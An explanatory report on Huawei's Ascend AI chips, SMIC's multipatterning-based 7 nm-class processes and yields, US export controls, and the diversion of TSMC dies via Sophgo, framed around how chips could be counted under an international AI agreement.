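# Huawei's Ascend chips and SMIC: AI chips made outside the allied supply chain, and what they mean for tracking chips

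## What is an AI chip made of, and who controls its supply chain?

Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics company, designs the Ascend line of processors for training and running AI models. Ascend is China's main alternative to the chips of Nvidia, the American market leader. Most other advanced AI chips come from a supply chain that runs through the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and the US government has been cutting Huawei off from that chain since 2019. Huawei has obtained silicon for Ascend from two foundries, which are companies that make chips to other firms' designs. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), mainland China's largest foundry, produces some of it with older machines. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the leading foundry in the allied chain, made some on orders from Sophgo, a Chinese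 chip designer, and that silicon was later found in Huawei's products.

Researchers have proposed international agreements to limit the computing power used for AI. Any such agreement needs a way to check how many AI chips each party has. One way is to count the chips as they leave the few factories that can make them. This is harder if a party has its own factories, or if chips leave an allied factory under another customer's name, and Huawei's case involves both.

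### Inside the package

The word "chip" can mean a single piece of silicon, called a die, or the finished device that holds several dies, called a package. Counts of "chips" here refer to packages. A chip factory, or fab, prints many dies at once on a wafer, a silicon disc 300 mm across, and then cuts the wafer up.

An AI chip has two main components, according to an analysis of Huawei's prospects by the research institute Epoch AI. The logic die does the computing. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) holds the data and feeds it to the logic die, which would otherwise sit idle much of the time. Memory makers build HBM by stacking dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, so that a lot of capacity fits into a small area. The stack has to sit right beside the logic die because thousands of very fine wires connect the two.

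Those wires run through the interposer, usually a thin piece of silicon that holds dense copper wiring and does no computing. Logic dies and memory stacks sit side by side on top of it. A single logic die can measure at most about 850 mm², so designers who want more computing power in one package wire several dies together through the interposer. Nvidia's Blackwell joins two large logic dies to eight stacks of HBM.

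### From design to data centre

Nvidia owns no fabs. Its engineers design the chip, largely with software from the American firms Synopsys and Cadence, and send the finished design to TSMC. TSMC then builds up the circuits layer by layer. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer, and other machines etch away or deposit material where the pattern allows.

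The finest layers require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines, and the Dutch government has not let it ship any to China. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193 nm light, and a fab that has only those must build up fine lines in several steps, a technique called multipatterning. Much of the other equipment comes from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

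SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM outside China. Their stacks go to a packaging plant, which mounts them on the interposer with the logic dies. TSMC does much of this packaging itself and calls its process CoWoS. Server makers then build the packages into racks for data centres. In its model of Huawei's production, Epoch AI allows five months from the start of an HBM wafer to the finished chip.

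Few firms remain at each step because entry is expensive and experience lowers the leader's costs further. An EUV lithography machine costs well over $100 million, and ASML took about two decades to make the technology work. Its Japanese rivals, Nikon and Canon, gave up on it. A leading-edge fab costs more than $20 billion. A foundry also raises its yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work, by processing many wafers, so customers tend to choose foundries that already have high volume. GlobalFoundries, an American competitor, abandoned its 7 nm process in 2018, which left TSMC, Samsung and Intel as the only firms outside China still working at the leading edge. In memory, price crashes reduced the number of firms. Qimonda of Germany went bankrupt in 2009 and Elpida of Japan in 2012, and Micron then bought Elpida.

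This concentration makes it easier both to count chips and to deny them to a buyer. Denying them requires control of only one step that the buyer cannot replace. A buyer with plenty of good logic dies but no HBM, for example, cannot make HBM-based chips. An accurate count requires complete coverage of at least one step, so if TSMC reports every wafer but SMIC reports none, the total is wrong. A second source of supply can therefore make a count wrong even when it is much too small to defeat an embargo.

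### Huawei, HiSilicon and SMIC

HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design arm, has depended on outside foundries, as Nvidia has. It began with TSMC, which Nvidia also uses. According to TechInsights' *Huawei Ascend 910 AI Processor Digital Floorplan Analysis*, the first Ascend 910 was made on TSMC's N7+ process and had interfaces for HBM2, an early generation of high-bandwidth memory. N7+ was the first TSMC process to use EUV light, so in that respect Huawei's 2019 chip was made on a better process than any SMIC can offer now. US rules ended Huawei's relationship with TSMC in 2020, and Barnes Richardson's *SMIC Added to BIS Entity List* (2020) describes SMIC as, in effect, Huawei's replacement foundry.

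In a September 2025 keynote, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Eric Xu (2025), one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, repeated his view that mainland China would lag in chip manufacturing "for a relatively long time". He described a strategy of joining large numbers of weaker chips into one machine, which Huawei calls a SuperPoD or supernode. The company has sounded more hopeful in private. According to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi Jinping in February 2025 that his worries about domestic chip production had eased. Ren also said he was leading more than 2,000 Chinese companies towards over 70 percent self-sufficiency across the semiconductor industry by 2028.

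| Chip | Year | Logic dies | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910 | 2019 | 1 | HBM2 |
| Ascend 910B | about 2023 | 1 | HBM2E |
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | 2, of about 665 mm² each | 128 GB of HBM2E |
| Ascend 950PR | early 2026 | 2, of about 400 mm² each | 128 GB; Huawei calls it HBM, Epoch AI doubts it |
| Ascend 950DT | late 2026 | 2, the same as in the 950PR | 144 GB of HBM |

The 910B's date is approximate, because Huawei brought the chip out with little publicity. For the 910C the year is that of large-scale deployment.

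The 950's logic dies are smaller than the 910C's, and Epoch AI thinks this is because Huawei changed suppliers. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, whereas the 950 relies much more on SMIC. A larger die is more likely to contain a defect, so a foundry with a less mature process loses fewer dies if they are small.

The two versions of the 950 use the same logic dies but different memory, because they are meant for different stages of running an AI model. In the first stage, prefill, the model processes the user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic but puts less strain on memory. In the second, decode, it generates its answer piece by piece, and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each piece. The 950PR, meant for prefill, has a memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second, while the 950DT, meant for decode and training, has 4 terabytes per second.

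Xu described the 950PR's memory as Huawei's own low-cost HBM. Epoch AI argues that it is probably closer to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower type common in phones and laptops. Part of the evidence is a purported photograph of the chip, in which the memory modules appear to sit too far from the logic dies to be HBM. The photograph is weak evidence because its origin is uncertain, but the inference also fits the fact that Chinese firms were producing very little HBM when the 950PR went into mass production. If Epoch AI is right, estimates of Huawei's output based only on HBM deliveries would miss the 950PR.

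Huawei has moved up the launch of its next chip, the Ascend 960, which Xu had scheduled for the last quarter of 2027. Huawei now plans to release one version in the first quarter of that year and another in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The Ascend 970 and 980 are to follow in 2028 and 2029, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026). The first computing cluster built on the 950DT began operating in November 2026, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026).

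### US export controls, 2019 to 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Department of Commerce, writes and administers most of the rules. Six dates matter here.

- May 16, 2019: Huawei goes on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a US licence to receive controlled goods, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019).
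- May 15, 2020: The Bureau of Industry and Security extends the licence requirement to certain goods that foreign factories make for Huawei, which cuts the company off from TSMC.
- August 17, 2020: The requirement widens to any deal in such goods to which a listed Huawei company is a party, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020).
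- December 18, 2020: SMIC joins the Entity List, as announced in the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Adds China's SMIC to the Entity List* (2020).
- October 7, 2022: The United States restricts sales to China of powerful AI chips and of the equipment for making advanced chips.
- December 2, 2024: Controls on HBM take effect, with most compliance due by December 31, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71* (2024).

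The 2019 listing covered 68 Huawei affiliates outside the United States, including HiSilicon Technologies, and the Bureau adopted a presumption that it would refuse licences. The listing did not stop TSMC from making chips to Huawei's designs in Taiwan, but the foreign-produced direct product rule of May 2020 did. Under this rule, the United States claims authority over certain goods made abroad if they are the product of American technology or software, or of a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. Every leading foundry needs American tools, so a US regulator could decide which customers a Taiwanese factory served. The August version added cases in which a listed Huawei company is only an intermediary or the end user. The rule therefore already formally covered chips that someone else ordered and Huawei ended up using, but enforcing it required knowing where the chips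 were going.

SMIC got milder treatment than Huawei. Its listing extended to related companies such as SJ Semiconductor, a packaging firm (Federal Register, 2020), but the presumption of refusal applied only to items "uniquely required" for making chips at 10 nm or below, according to a legal commentary published on JD Supra at the time. Few machines meet that description. The same DUV lithography machine can print 28 nm chips and, with multipatterning, 7 nm chips, so SMIC could still apply for much of the equipment it could use without facing that presumption.

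CSIS describes a different flaw in the October 2022 rules. They restricted only AI chips that exceeded thresholds on both processing power and the speed of connections between chips. Nvidia could bring finished chips under one of these thresholds by blowing tiny electrical fuses built into them, though officials had assumed it would need years to design such a product. It slowed the connections of its A100 this way, left the processing power unchanged, and sold the result in China as the A800. The H800, a modified version of the newer H100, followed. Former officials told CSIS that the problem was clear inside the government by December 2022, but the government did not correct the rules until October 2023. In the meantime, Chinese firms legally bought very large numbers of these chips.

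The 2024 HBM controls were the first to treat memory as a separate item. Before then, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia chips could still buy Korean memory for its own chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) again relies on the direct product rule, because SK Hynix and Samsung, like TSMC, are not American companies.

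### Counting chips for an agreement

An export control is a decision by one government about what others may buy. Supply-chain tracking means counting chips as fabs and packaging plants make them, and following them to their users. In an international agreement on AI, tracking would establish how many chips exist and who holds them. The parties could then compare those figures with the limits they had accepted, such as a ceiling on the computing power each party may run without monitoring.

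As in a stock-take, a party's holdings at the end of the year should equal its holdings at the start, plus the chips it made or imported, minus those it exported or scrapped. Because a package contains parts from several suppliers, inspectors could also check one firm's figures against another's. Suppose a foundry reports two million working Blackwell dies, and the memory makers report delivering eight million stacks of HBM for them. Each package uses two dies and eight stacks, so that is enough for one million packages. If the packaging plant reports only 900,000, inspectors would know to ask whether the other 200,000 dies and 800,000 stacks are in storage, failed in assembly, or went somewhere else.

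Huawei now discloses much less than this. At its annual conference in September 2026, it said it had shipped more than 1,000 supernodes to over 370 customers. They run on the 910C, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). A 910C supernode holds up to 384 chips, so 1,000 full-size systems would contain 384,000. But AsiaOne noted that Huawei did not name the customers or break down the shipments, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the systems are full-size.

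Packages also differ in computing power, so counts are usually converted to H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI calculates it from total processing power, a measure that US export rules also use. A chip's total processing power is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, for a score of roughly 15,800. The Ascend 950DT performs 1,000 trillion, for a score of 8,000. One 950DT is therefore about half an H100-equivalent, and 100,000 of them are about 51,000 H100-equivalents.

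The older 910C scores higher on this measure than the 950DT. Huawei's figure for a full supernode works out at about 780 trillion operations per second per chip on 16-bit numbers, or nearly 0.8 of an H100. An inspector who counted only packages would treat equal shipments of 910Cs and 950DTs as the same, even though the 910Cs hold over 50% more computing power. H100-equivalents don't account for memory or software. The 950DT's memory is about as fast as the H100's, so it may do better in the decode stage than its score suggests. But Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's, so Epoch AI expects Ascend chips to deliver less in practice than their H100-equivalents imply.

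## How does SMIC make 7 nm-class chips without EUV machines?

SMIC has only DUV lithography machines, so it relies on multipatterning for the finest layers of a 7 nm-class chip. TSMC also used multipatterning instead of EUV for its first 7 nm chips, in 2018. Multipatterning adds steps to the processing of each wafer, and each added step can spoil dies. This affects both Huawei's costs and estimates of how many chips are made, because a fab's output of working chips depends on its yield as much as on the number of wafers it processes.

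### The limit of a single exposure

ASML gives the smallest feature that a lithography machine can print as

CD = k1 × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, equals half the pitch in a row of evenly spaced lines. The pitch is the distance from the middle of one line to the middle of the next. λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus on the wafer. The factor k1 covers everything else, such as the mask and the light-sensitive coating, and has a physical lower limit of 0.25.

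NA cannot exceed 1 in air. The most advanced DUV machines raise it to 1.35 by holding a film of water between the lens and the wafer, a technique called immersion. At the k1 limit of 0.25, 193 nm light then gives a half-pitch of 0.25 × 193 / 1.35 = 35.7 nm, or a pitch of about 71 nm. Fabs stay somewhat above this limit because the image loses contrast near it. At a k1 of 0.28, the half-pitch is 40 nm and the pitch is 80 nm.

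A standard EUV machine has a smaller numerical aperture, 0.33, but its wavelength is 14 times shorter. At the same k1, it could print a pitch of about 23 nm, though in practice fabs' single-exposure limit is closer to 30 nm.

A 7 nm-class chip needs pitches of about 30 to 40 nm in its finest layers. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) gives measurements from a teardown of a Huawei phone processor made on N+3, SMIC's most advanced process. (STEEL is the teardown laboratory of the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis.) The fins, thin ridges of silicon that carry the current in each transistor, are about 32 nm apart. The lowest layer of wires has a pitch of 32.5 nm, and the two layers above it have pitches of 38 and 40 nm. Three of the higher layers have pitches of 80 to 82 nm, which is the limit the formula gives for a single exposure.

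### Splitting one layer into several steps

The most direct way past the limit is litho-etch-litho-etch. Engineers split the lines of one layer alternately between two masks, the stencils that carry the pattern, so that the lines on each mask are 80 nm apart. The fab exposes the first mask and etches its lines into a hard film on the wafer. It then applies a fresh light-sensitive coating, exposes the second mask with its lines midway between the first set, and etches again. A final etch transfers both sets into the layer below, where the lines are 40 nm apart.

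This works only if the second exposure lands in the right place. Suppose the lines and gaps should both be 20 nm wide, but the second set of lines lands 4 nm too far to the right. The gaps then alternate between 24 nm and 16 nm. Wires on either side of a narrow gap are more likely to short-circuit, and they slow each other's signals.

Self-aligned double patterning avoids the second set of lines:

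1. The fab prints a row of temporary ridges, called mandrels, 80 nm apart.
2. It coats them with a thin film of even thickness, which covers their tops, their sides and the floor between them.
3. It etches straight down until the film has gone from the tops and the floor. A thin wall, or spacer, remains on each side of every mandrel.
4. It removes the mandrels, which leaves two walls for each one, 40 nm apart.
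5. It uses the walls as a stencil to etch the layer below.

The thickness of the film now sets the positions of the lines, and a fab can control thickness more precisely than it can align two exposures. The walls form closed loops around the mandrels, but a circuit needs separate wires of different lengths, so the fab has to cut the loops and lines with at least one more exposure. Alignment still matters in this step because each cut must hit its own line and miss the neighbours. The method also suits only straight, parallel lines of a few widths, which limits what designers can draw.

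In self-aligned quadruple patterning, the fab runs the sequence twice, using the walls from the first round as mandrels for the second. SMIC appears to make N+3's fins this way. The STEEL Team and colleagues inferred from the fin spacing in two parts of the chip that SMIC prints mandrels 128 nm apart, which gives walls 64 nm apart after the first round and 32 nm apart after the second. The lowest wires are also consistent with quadruple patterning, since their widths alternate between roughly 21.5 and 24 nm, an unevenness that two rounds of film deposition leave. The wires at 38 and 40 nm are consistent with double patterning.

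| Method | Finest practical pitch | Exposures per layer | Main source of misplaced features |
|---|---|---|---|
| One DUV exposure | about 80 nm | 1 | alignment with the layer below |
| Litho-etch-litho-etch | about 40 nm | 2 | alignment between the two sets of lines |
| Self-aligned double patterning | about 40 nm | 1, plus at least 1 for cuts | alignment of the cuts |
| Self-aligned quadruple patterning | below 40 nm | 1, plus usually several for cuts | alignment of the cuts; errors in two films |
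| One EUV exposure | about 30 nm | 1 | alignment with the layer below |

Each exposure needs its own mask and another pass through a lithography machine. If a layer takes one exposure for mandrels and two for cuts, a machine can finish only a third as many wafers in the same time as it could for a single-exposure layer. A DUV exposure is faster than an EUV one, which partly offsets this. But quadruple patterning also adds two rounds of deposition and etching, with cleaning and measurement in between, so the fab needs more machines for those steps and each wafer spends longer in production.

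SMIC needs the extra work only for the finest layers. Most of N+3's upper wiring has pitches of 80 nm or more. EUV doesn't remove the need for multipatterning altogether. TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process that uses EUV, has wires at a pitch of about 40 nm, which is consistent with double patterning. The STEEL Team and colleagues found no sign of quadruple patterning in N6's wires. They stress this difference from SMIC, which reaches a similar density through a more difficult process and, in their judgment, doesn't match N6 on cost or maturity.

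### From N+1 to N+3

SMIC names its recent processes by generation, such as N+1 and N+2, rather than by a length in nanometers. SemiAnalysis reported in 2022 that SMIC was already shipping 7 nm chips made on N+1. N+2 followed in 2023 with the Kirin 9000S, a Huawei phone processor. After losing access to TSMC, Huawei had relied on Qualcomm processors, which export controls limited to 4G, for its flagship phones. The Kirin 9000S ended that reliance, but it was made on an older class of process than its predecessor, the Kirin 9000, which TSMC made on its 5 nm line. Huawei used N+2 for two more phone processors, the Kirin 9010 and 9020.

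N+3 appeared in late 2025 in the Kirin 9030, and Epoch AI expects the Ascend 950 and 960 to use it too. The table compares its main dimensions with those of N+2 and TSMC's N6. A standard cell is a small ready-made circuit that designers repeat in rows, so its height and the gate pitch largely determine how much logic fits on a die.

| Dimension, in nm | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
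| Height of a standard cell | 252 | 228 | 240 |
| Gate pitch | 63 | 57 | 57 |
| Pitch of the lowest wires | 40 | 32.5 | 40 |
| Pitch of the second wire layer | 42 | 38 | 57 |
| Pitch of the third wire layer | 42 | 40 | 40 |

The measurements come from the STEEL Team and colleagues, and the N+2 pitches are calculated from the percentage reductions they give. From N+2 to N+3, cell height and gate spacing each fell by about 10%, which shrinks a typical circuit by 18%. One processor core allows a rough check because Huawei hardly changed its design between the Kirin 9020 and the 9030. The core takes up about 22% less area in the newer chip, mostly because of the new process, with the rest probably due to a tidier layout.

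Finer lines account for only part of the gain in density. SMIC and its customers also saved area by rearranging the cell. Each transistor has two fins, where early processes of this type had three or four. The gate contact sits directly on top of the working part of the gate, which frees the space beside it. Neighbouring cells are isolated by one gate-width instead of two. However, fewer fins carry less current, and tighter isolation makes transistors more sensitive to what lies next to them.

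The result is a density of 113.4 million transistors per mm², compared with 107.7 million for TSMC's N6. Despite the similar density, SMIC's chips don't perform as well as the best ones. Apple's low-power phone core does 20% more integer arithmetic than Huawei's fastest core while using 1 watt instead of 4.5. Some of that gap comes from Huawei's core design and some from the manufacturing process, since Apple uses newer TSMC processes. AI chips with less efficient transistors need more electricity and cooling for the same computation.

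SMIC is also licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes, on the government's orders, to HLMC, part of the Hua Hong group of Chinese foundries, according to the STEEL Team and colleagues. A count that covered every SMIC fab could therefore still miss Chinese production of this class.

### 7 nm or 5 nm?

Published accounts label N+3 as either 7 nm or 5 nm, partly because SMIC had not published a roadmap that named such a process. When the Kirin 9030 came out, observers variously guessed that its process was 5 nm, 6 nm or an improved N+2, according to TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*. The company's teardown identified the process as N+3 but did not settle whether to call it 7 nm or 5 nm. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) describes N+3 as a scaled version of SMIC's 7 nm-class technology, but significantly less dense than TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes. A week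 later, TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) described its performance as "approaching 5nm-class technology".

SMIC's N+3 can reasonably be described as either an unusually good 7 nm process or a weak 5 nm one. It is about 5% denser than TSMC's N6 and 18% less dense than TSMC's 5 nm process, which has about 138 million transistors per mm² on the measure that the STEEL Team and colleagues use.

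TechNode's *Huawei unveils Kirin 9050 Pro chip, debuts new Mate XT 2* (2026) reports a third figure, Huawei's own, of 155 million transistors per mm² for its previous generation of phone chip, made on N+3. At face value, that would put N+3 ahead of TSMC's 5 nm process, but Huawei probably calculates density differently. SemiAnalysis uses a weighted average of two common circuits, a simple logic gate and a storage element, and has converted Huawei's roadmap to the same basis. Huawei's figures are about 36% higher than the converted ones in 2025, 2030 and 2031. Such a constant gap suggests a difference in method, which would mean Huawei's densities are not directly comparable with those of other firms.

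### How die size affects yield

The density of a process says little about how many working chips come out of it. The simplest model of yield assumes that defects fall on the wafer at random, like raindrops on paving stones. If there are D defects per mm² on average, a die of area A will contain A × D of them on average, and the chance that it contains none is

Y = exp(−A × D)

Y is the yield. Doubling the area squares it: if 70% of small dies work, only 49% of dies twice the size will.

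A large die also wastes more of the wafer, because rectangles fit badly into a circle. For a wafer of diameter d, a common approximation for the number of whole dies is

N = πd² / (4A) − πd / √(2A)

The first term is the wafer's area divided by the area of a die. The second term subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge.

Epoch AI applies the yield model to Huawei's Kirin 9020, which has a 137 mm² die, and assumes that 70% of these dies work. That implies 0.0026 defects per mm², or about one for every 4 cm² of silicon. The same calculation can be applied to the larger dies in Huawei's AI chips. At this defect density, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work. Because the 70% is an assumption, the table also shows results for 60% and 80%.

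| Die area | Whole dies per wafer | Yield if 60% of Kirin dies work | Yield if 70% work | Yield if 80% work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² (Kirin 9020) | 459 | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| 400 mm² (Ascend 950) | 143 | 23% | 35% | 52% |
| 665 mm² (Ascend 910C) | 80 | 8% | 18% | 34% |
| 800 mm² (near the maximum) | 65 | 5% | 12% | 27% |

These figures are illustrative, but they show why Huawei shrank the 950's dies when it came to rely more on SMIC. If 70% of Kirin dies work, a wafer gives about 14 working dies of 665 mm² or 51 of 400 mm². At two dies per package, that is enough for 7 packages of the 910C or 25 of the 950. Each 910C package has more computing power, but a wafer of 950 dies would still provide more than twice as much in total. The smaller die gives almost five times as many packages if 60% of Kirin dies work and almost three times as many if 80% do.

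The model probably underestimates the yield of large dies, because real defects tend to cluster, so several land on one die and leave others clean. An AI chip also contains many copies of the same core, so a designer can switch off a faulty one and sell the chip with fewer working cores. However, the Kirin 9020 is made on N+2, while the Ascend 950 uses N+3, which may have more defects because it is newer and more difficult.

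The connections between small dies take up area and power, and an assembly fault can waste working dies. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) still treats smaller dies combined with advanced packaging as the way for China's AI chip firms in general to reach reasonable yields and large volumes.

### Reported yields

All the public figures for SMIC's yield, including the assumed 70%, come from press reports with unnamed sources or from analysts' models, not from published factory data.

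The lowest yield figure is for Cambricon, another Chinese designer of AI chips, which also uses N+2. About 20% of its largest dies work, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. This is close to the 18% in the table, but the match means little without knowing the area of Cambricon's dies. The figure also depends on whether dies that miss their target speed or voltage count as failures even if Cambricon can sell them in a cheaper product.

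The usually cited yield for the Ascend 910C is 40%. Tsai and Li, in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*, attribute this figure to industry sources quoted by the Financial Times and add that Huawei was aiming for 60%. TechPowerUp (2025) says the yield had allegedly doubled from 20% within a year. Both articles rely on the same Financial Times report, so they don't confirm each other.

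More seriously, the 40% figure would overstate what SMIC can do if Huawei's sources were describing output that included TSMC dies. The reports present the 910C as an SMIC chip, but a teardown cited by Epoch AI found TSMC logic dies inside one. It is also unclear whether 40% refers to the dies on a wafer or to finished packages, which can fail in assembly even if both dies work.

Yields can also fall after a process has matured. Shilov, in *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields*, reports that before the 910C, foreign suppliers were reluctant to service their machines in China because of US sanctions, and breakdowns and defective chips became more common in SMIC's Ascend production. SemiAnalysis, in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, assumes lower yields for SMIC than for TSMC, Intel or Samsung, but thinks SMIC can very likely do better than it assumes. This is an informed guess about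 a process that should improve with volume.

The uncertainty greatly affects any estimate of output. If SMIC's yield on the 910C's 665 mm² dies really was 40%, the same defect density would mean a yield of 58% at 400 mm², instead of 35%. One wafer would then supply 41 Ascend 950 packages instead of 25. An inspector with a perfect count of SMIC's wafers but no yield data could be wrong about the number of chips by more than half.

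### N+4, N+5 and stacked dies

SMIC can still make its circuits denser with DUV, but the next step will be harder than the last. The STEEL Team and colleagues sketch a possible N+4 with a cell height of 198 nm and a gate pitch of 54 nm. It would reach about 138 million transistors per mm², roughly the same as TSMC's 5 nm process, which went into production in 2020. To connect the smaller cells, SMIC would have to reduce the pitch of the third wire layer to about 35 nm, which is too fine for double patterning and would require quadruple patterning. The second layer would probably need quadruple patterning too, unless SMIC spaced its wires further apart and accepted less flexible designs. N+4 could therefore need quadruple patterning for three layers of wires, compared with only one in N+3.

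Their N+5 would reach about 164 million by moving the power wiring to the back of the wafer, which leaves more room for signals on the front. SMIC could then relax some of the finest pitches, but it would have to thin the wafer, turn it over and line up new contacts with the transistors on the other side. These are estimates of what is physically feasible; SMIC has announced neither process in this form.

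Neither would account for the gains Huawei has promised. Its roadmap implies a fourfold increase in performance per chip between the Ascend 950 and the 970, which is due in late 2028. Epoch AI expects the 970 to move to N+4, which would increase transistor density by only about 20%. Most of the remaining gain would have to come from larger dies or more dies per package. Larger dies would undo some of the benefit of the 950's design, and packages with more parts can fail in more ways.

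Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. According to TrendForce, Huawei defines it as dividing digital, analogue and memory circuits among vertically stacked active layers. The transistors stay the same size, but twice as many fit above a given area. Some signals also travel a short distance up or down instead of a long way across the die, which saves time and power.

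This requires very fine connections between the layers. HBM makers have traditionally joined their layers with tiny solder bumps, but those are too large for a logic circuit split across two dies. Huawei uses hybrid bonding, which joins the copper pads on one die directly to those on the other. Silicon Semiconductor's *Huawei outlines “τ Scaling” vision for the post Moore semiconductor era* reports a rule of thumb from He Tingbo, who heads Huawei's semiconductor business. For LogicFolding to work well, the spacing between bonds must be less than three times the spacing between wires in the die's top wiring layer.

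The first product is the Kirin 9050 Pro, a phone processor that Huawei launched in September 2026. According to Huawei, it has 238 million transistors per mm² of footprint, up from 155 million, without a new process node. If Huawei's counting method still gives figures 36% higher than SemiAnalysis's, that is about 175 million by SemiAnalysis's method.

Photographs of the Kirin 9050 Pro's dies suggest a less ambitious design than the name LogicFolding implies. They show two dies of about 121 mm² each, one for logic and the other for SRAM, the fast memory used in caches, according to *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Downing (2026), in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, similarly describes the lower die as mostly cache and input/output circuits. Bùi, in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin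 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, compares the design to AMD's method of adding a layer of memory to a processor. Before the launch, the STEEL Team and colleagues had written that LogicFolding would differ from AMD's method by splitting the same block of logic across several dies. The Kirin 9050 Pro is good evidence that Huawei can bond two dies of this size in a product on sale, but weaker evidence that it can divide the logic itself.

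One commentator quoted by 凤凰网 thinks the photographs show an N+3 logic die on an N+2 memory die. If so, stacking also lets Huawei reserve its newest process for the circuits that gain most from it. The commentator also suspects that the yield of finished packages is still low, because only the Mate 90 Pro Max and the models above it have the chip.

The first Ascend chip with LogicFolding, the 990, is due in 2030. An AI chip is much harder to stack than a phone chip. It draws hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone processor, and the heat has to escape through two layers of silicon. Yield is another obstacle, because both dies have to work. Using the defect density from its Kirin example, Epoch AI calculates that about half of two-die stacks would work at 137 mm² but only about 1% at 800 mm², before bonding losses.

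That calculation assumes the fab bonds two whole wafers face to face without sorting the dies first, so a faulty die on one wafer ruins a good die opposite it. Two wafers of 800 mm² dies would give about one working stack. If the fab cut up both wafers, tested the dies and bonded only the good ones, it could make about eight. But placing dies one at a time is slower, and Epoch AI thinks LogicFolding depends mainly on machines that bond whole wafers. Huawei could also keep the dies small, as it did with the 950.

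Even if all of this works, other companies will be stacking dies too. By SemiAnalysis's measure, Huawei's roadmap reaches 295 million transistors per mm² in 2031, while AMD's MI450X, which stacks two dies made on newer TSMC processes, has about 460 million in 2026. LogicFolding also makes individual chips more powerful without giving SMIC more transistors per wafer, because each folded chip uses two layers of silicon.

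## How did dies made by TSMC reach Huawei's Ascend chips?

Huawei got silicon for Ascend from TSMC as well as SMIC. In 2023 and 2024, TSMC made probably more than two million dies that ended up with Huawei. Sophgo had placed the orders, and it was not on the Entity List at the time.

The diversion came to light in October 2024, when TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B accelerator and found a TSMC die inside. Until then, most observers had believed SMIC made the 910B and had therefore seen it as evidence that China could already make AI chips by itself.

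### Why observers credited SMIC

After Huawei lost access to TSMC, SMIC had the only active 7 nm production line in China, so it seemed to be the only possible maker of a new Ascend chip that appeared in 2023.

Photographs of the dies appeared to confirm this. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* compared pictures of two computing dies, published by someone using the name Kurnalsalts. The die from the original Ascend 910, which TSMC made in 2019, measured 14.6 by 31.25 mm and had 32 cores. The 910B's die was larger, at 21.32 by 31.22 mm, but appeared to have only 25. Either SMIC's process packed transistors much less densely than TSMC's, or Huawei had greatly enlarged each core. The article called enlarged cores unlikely and concluded that SMIC had probably made the die with its N+1 process.

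The measurements fit the second explanation better. Total die area per core rose 87%, from 14.3 to 26.6 mm². But a standard-height circuit cell one gate pitch wide is only about 16% larger in SMIC's N+2 than in TSMC's N6, according to the dimensions given earlier. The comparison is rough because N+1 may be less dense than N+2. Even so, the process alone is unlikely to explain most of the increase, and Huawei had probably changed the design.

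A photograph of this kind shows the arrangement of a die's cores, memory and connections, which is good evidence of who designed the chip but weak evidence of who made it. It is uncertain which foundry made the photographed die. CSIS describes both TSMC and SMIC as manufacturers of 910B dies, and it uses the photographed die's area, 665.61 mm², to estimate SMIC's output per wafer.

### How a teardown identifies the maker

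To identify the foundry, a laboratory has to open the package. Technicians remove the lid, dissolve the material around the die and examine the die's surface under an optical microscope. Designers and foundries often leave markings in the metal layers, such as a part number, a year or a code for the mask version. The technicians also measure the die's outline to compare it with known products. However, a company that wants to hide its supplier can omit or change the markings, and several foundries can make a die of the same size.

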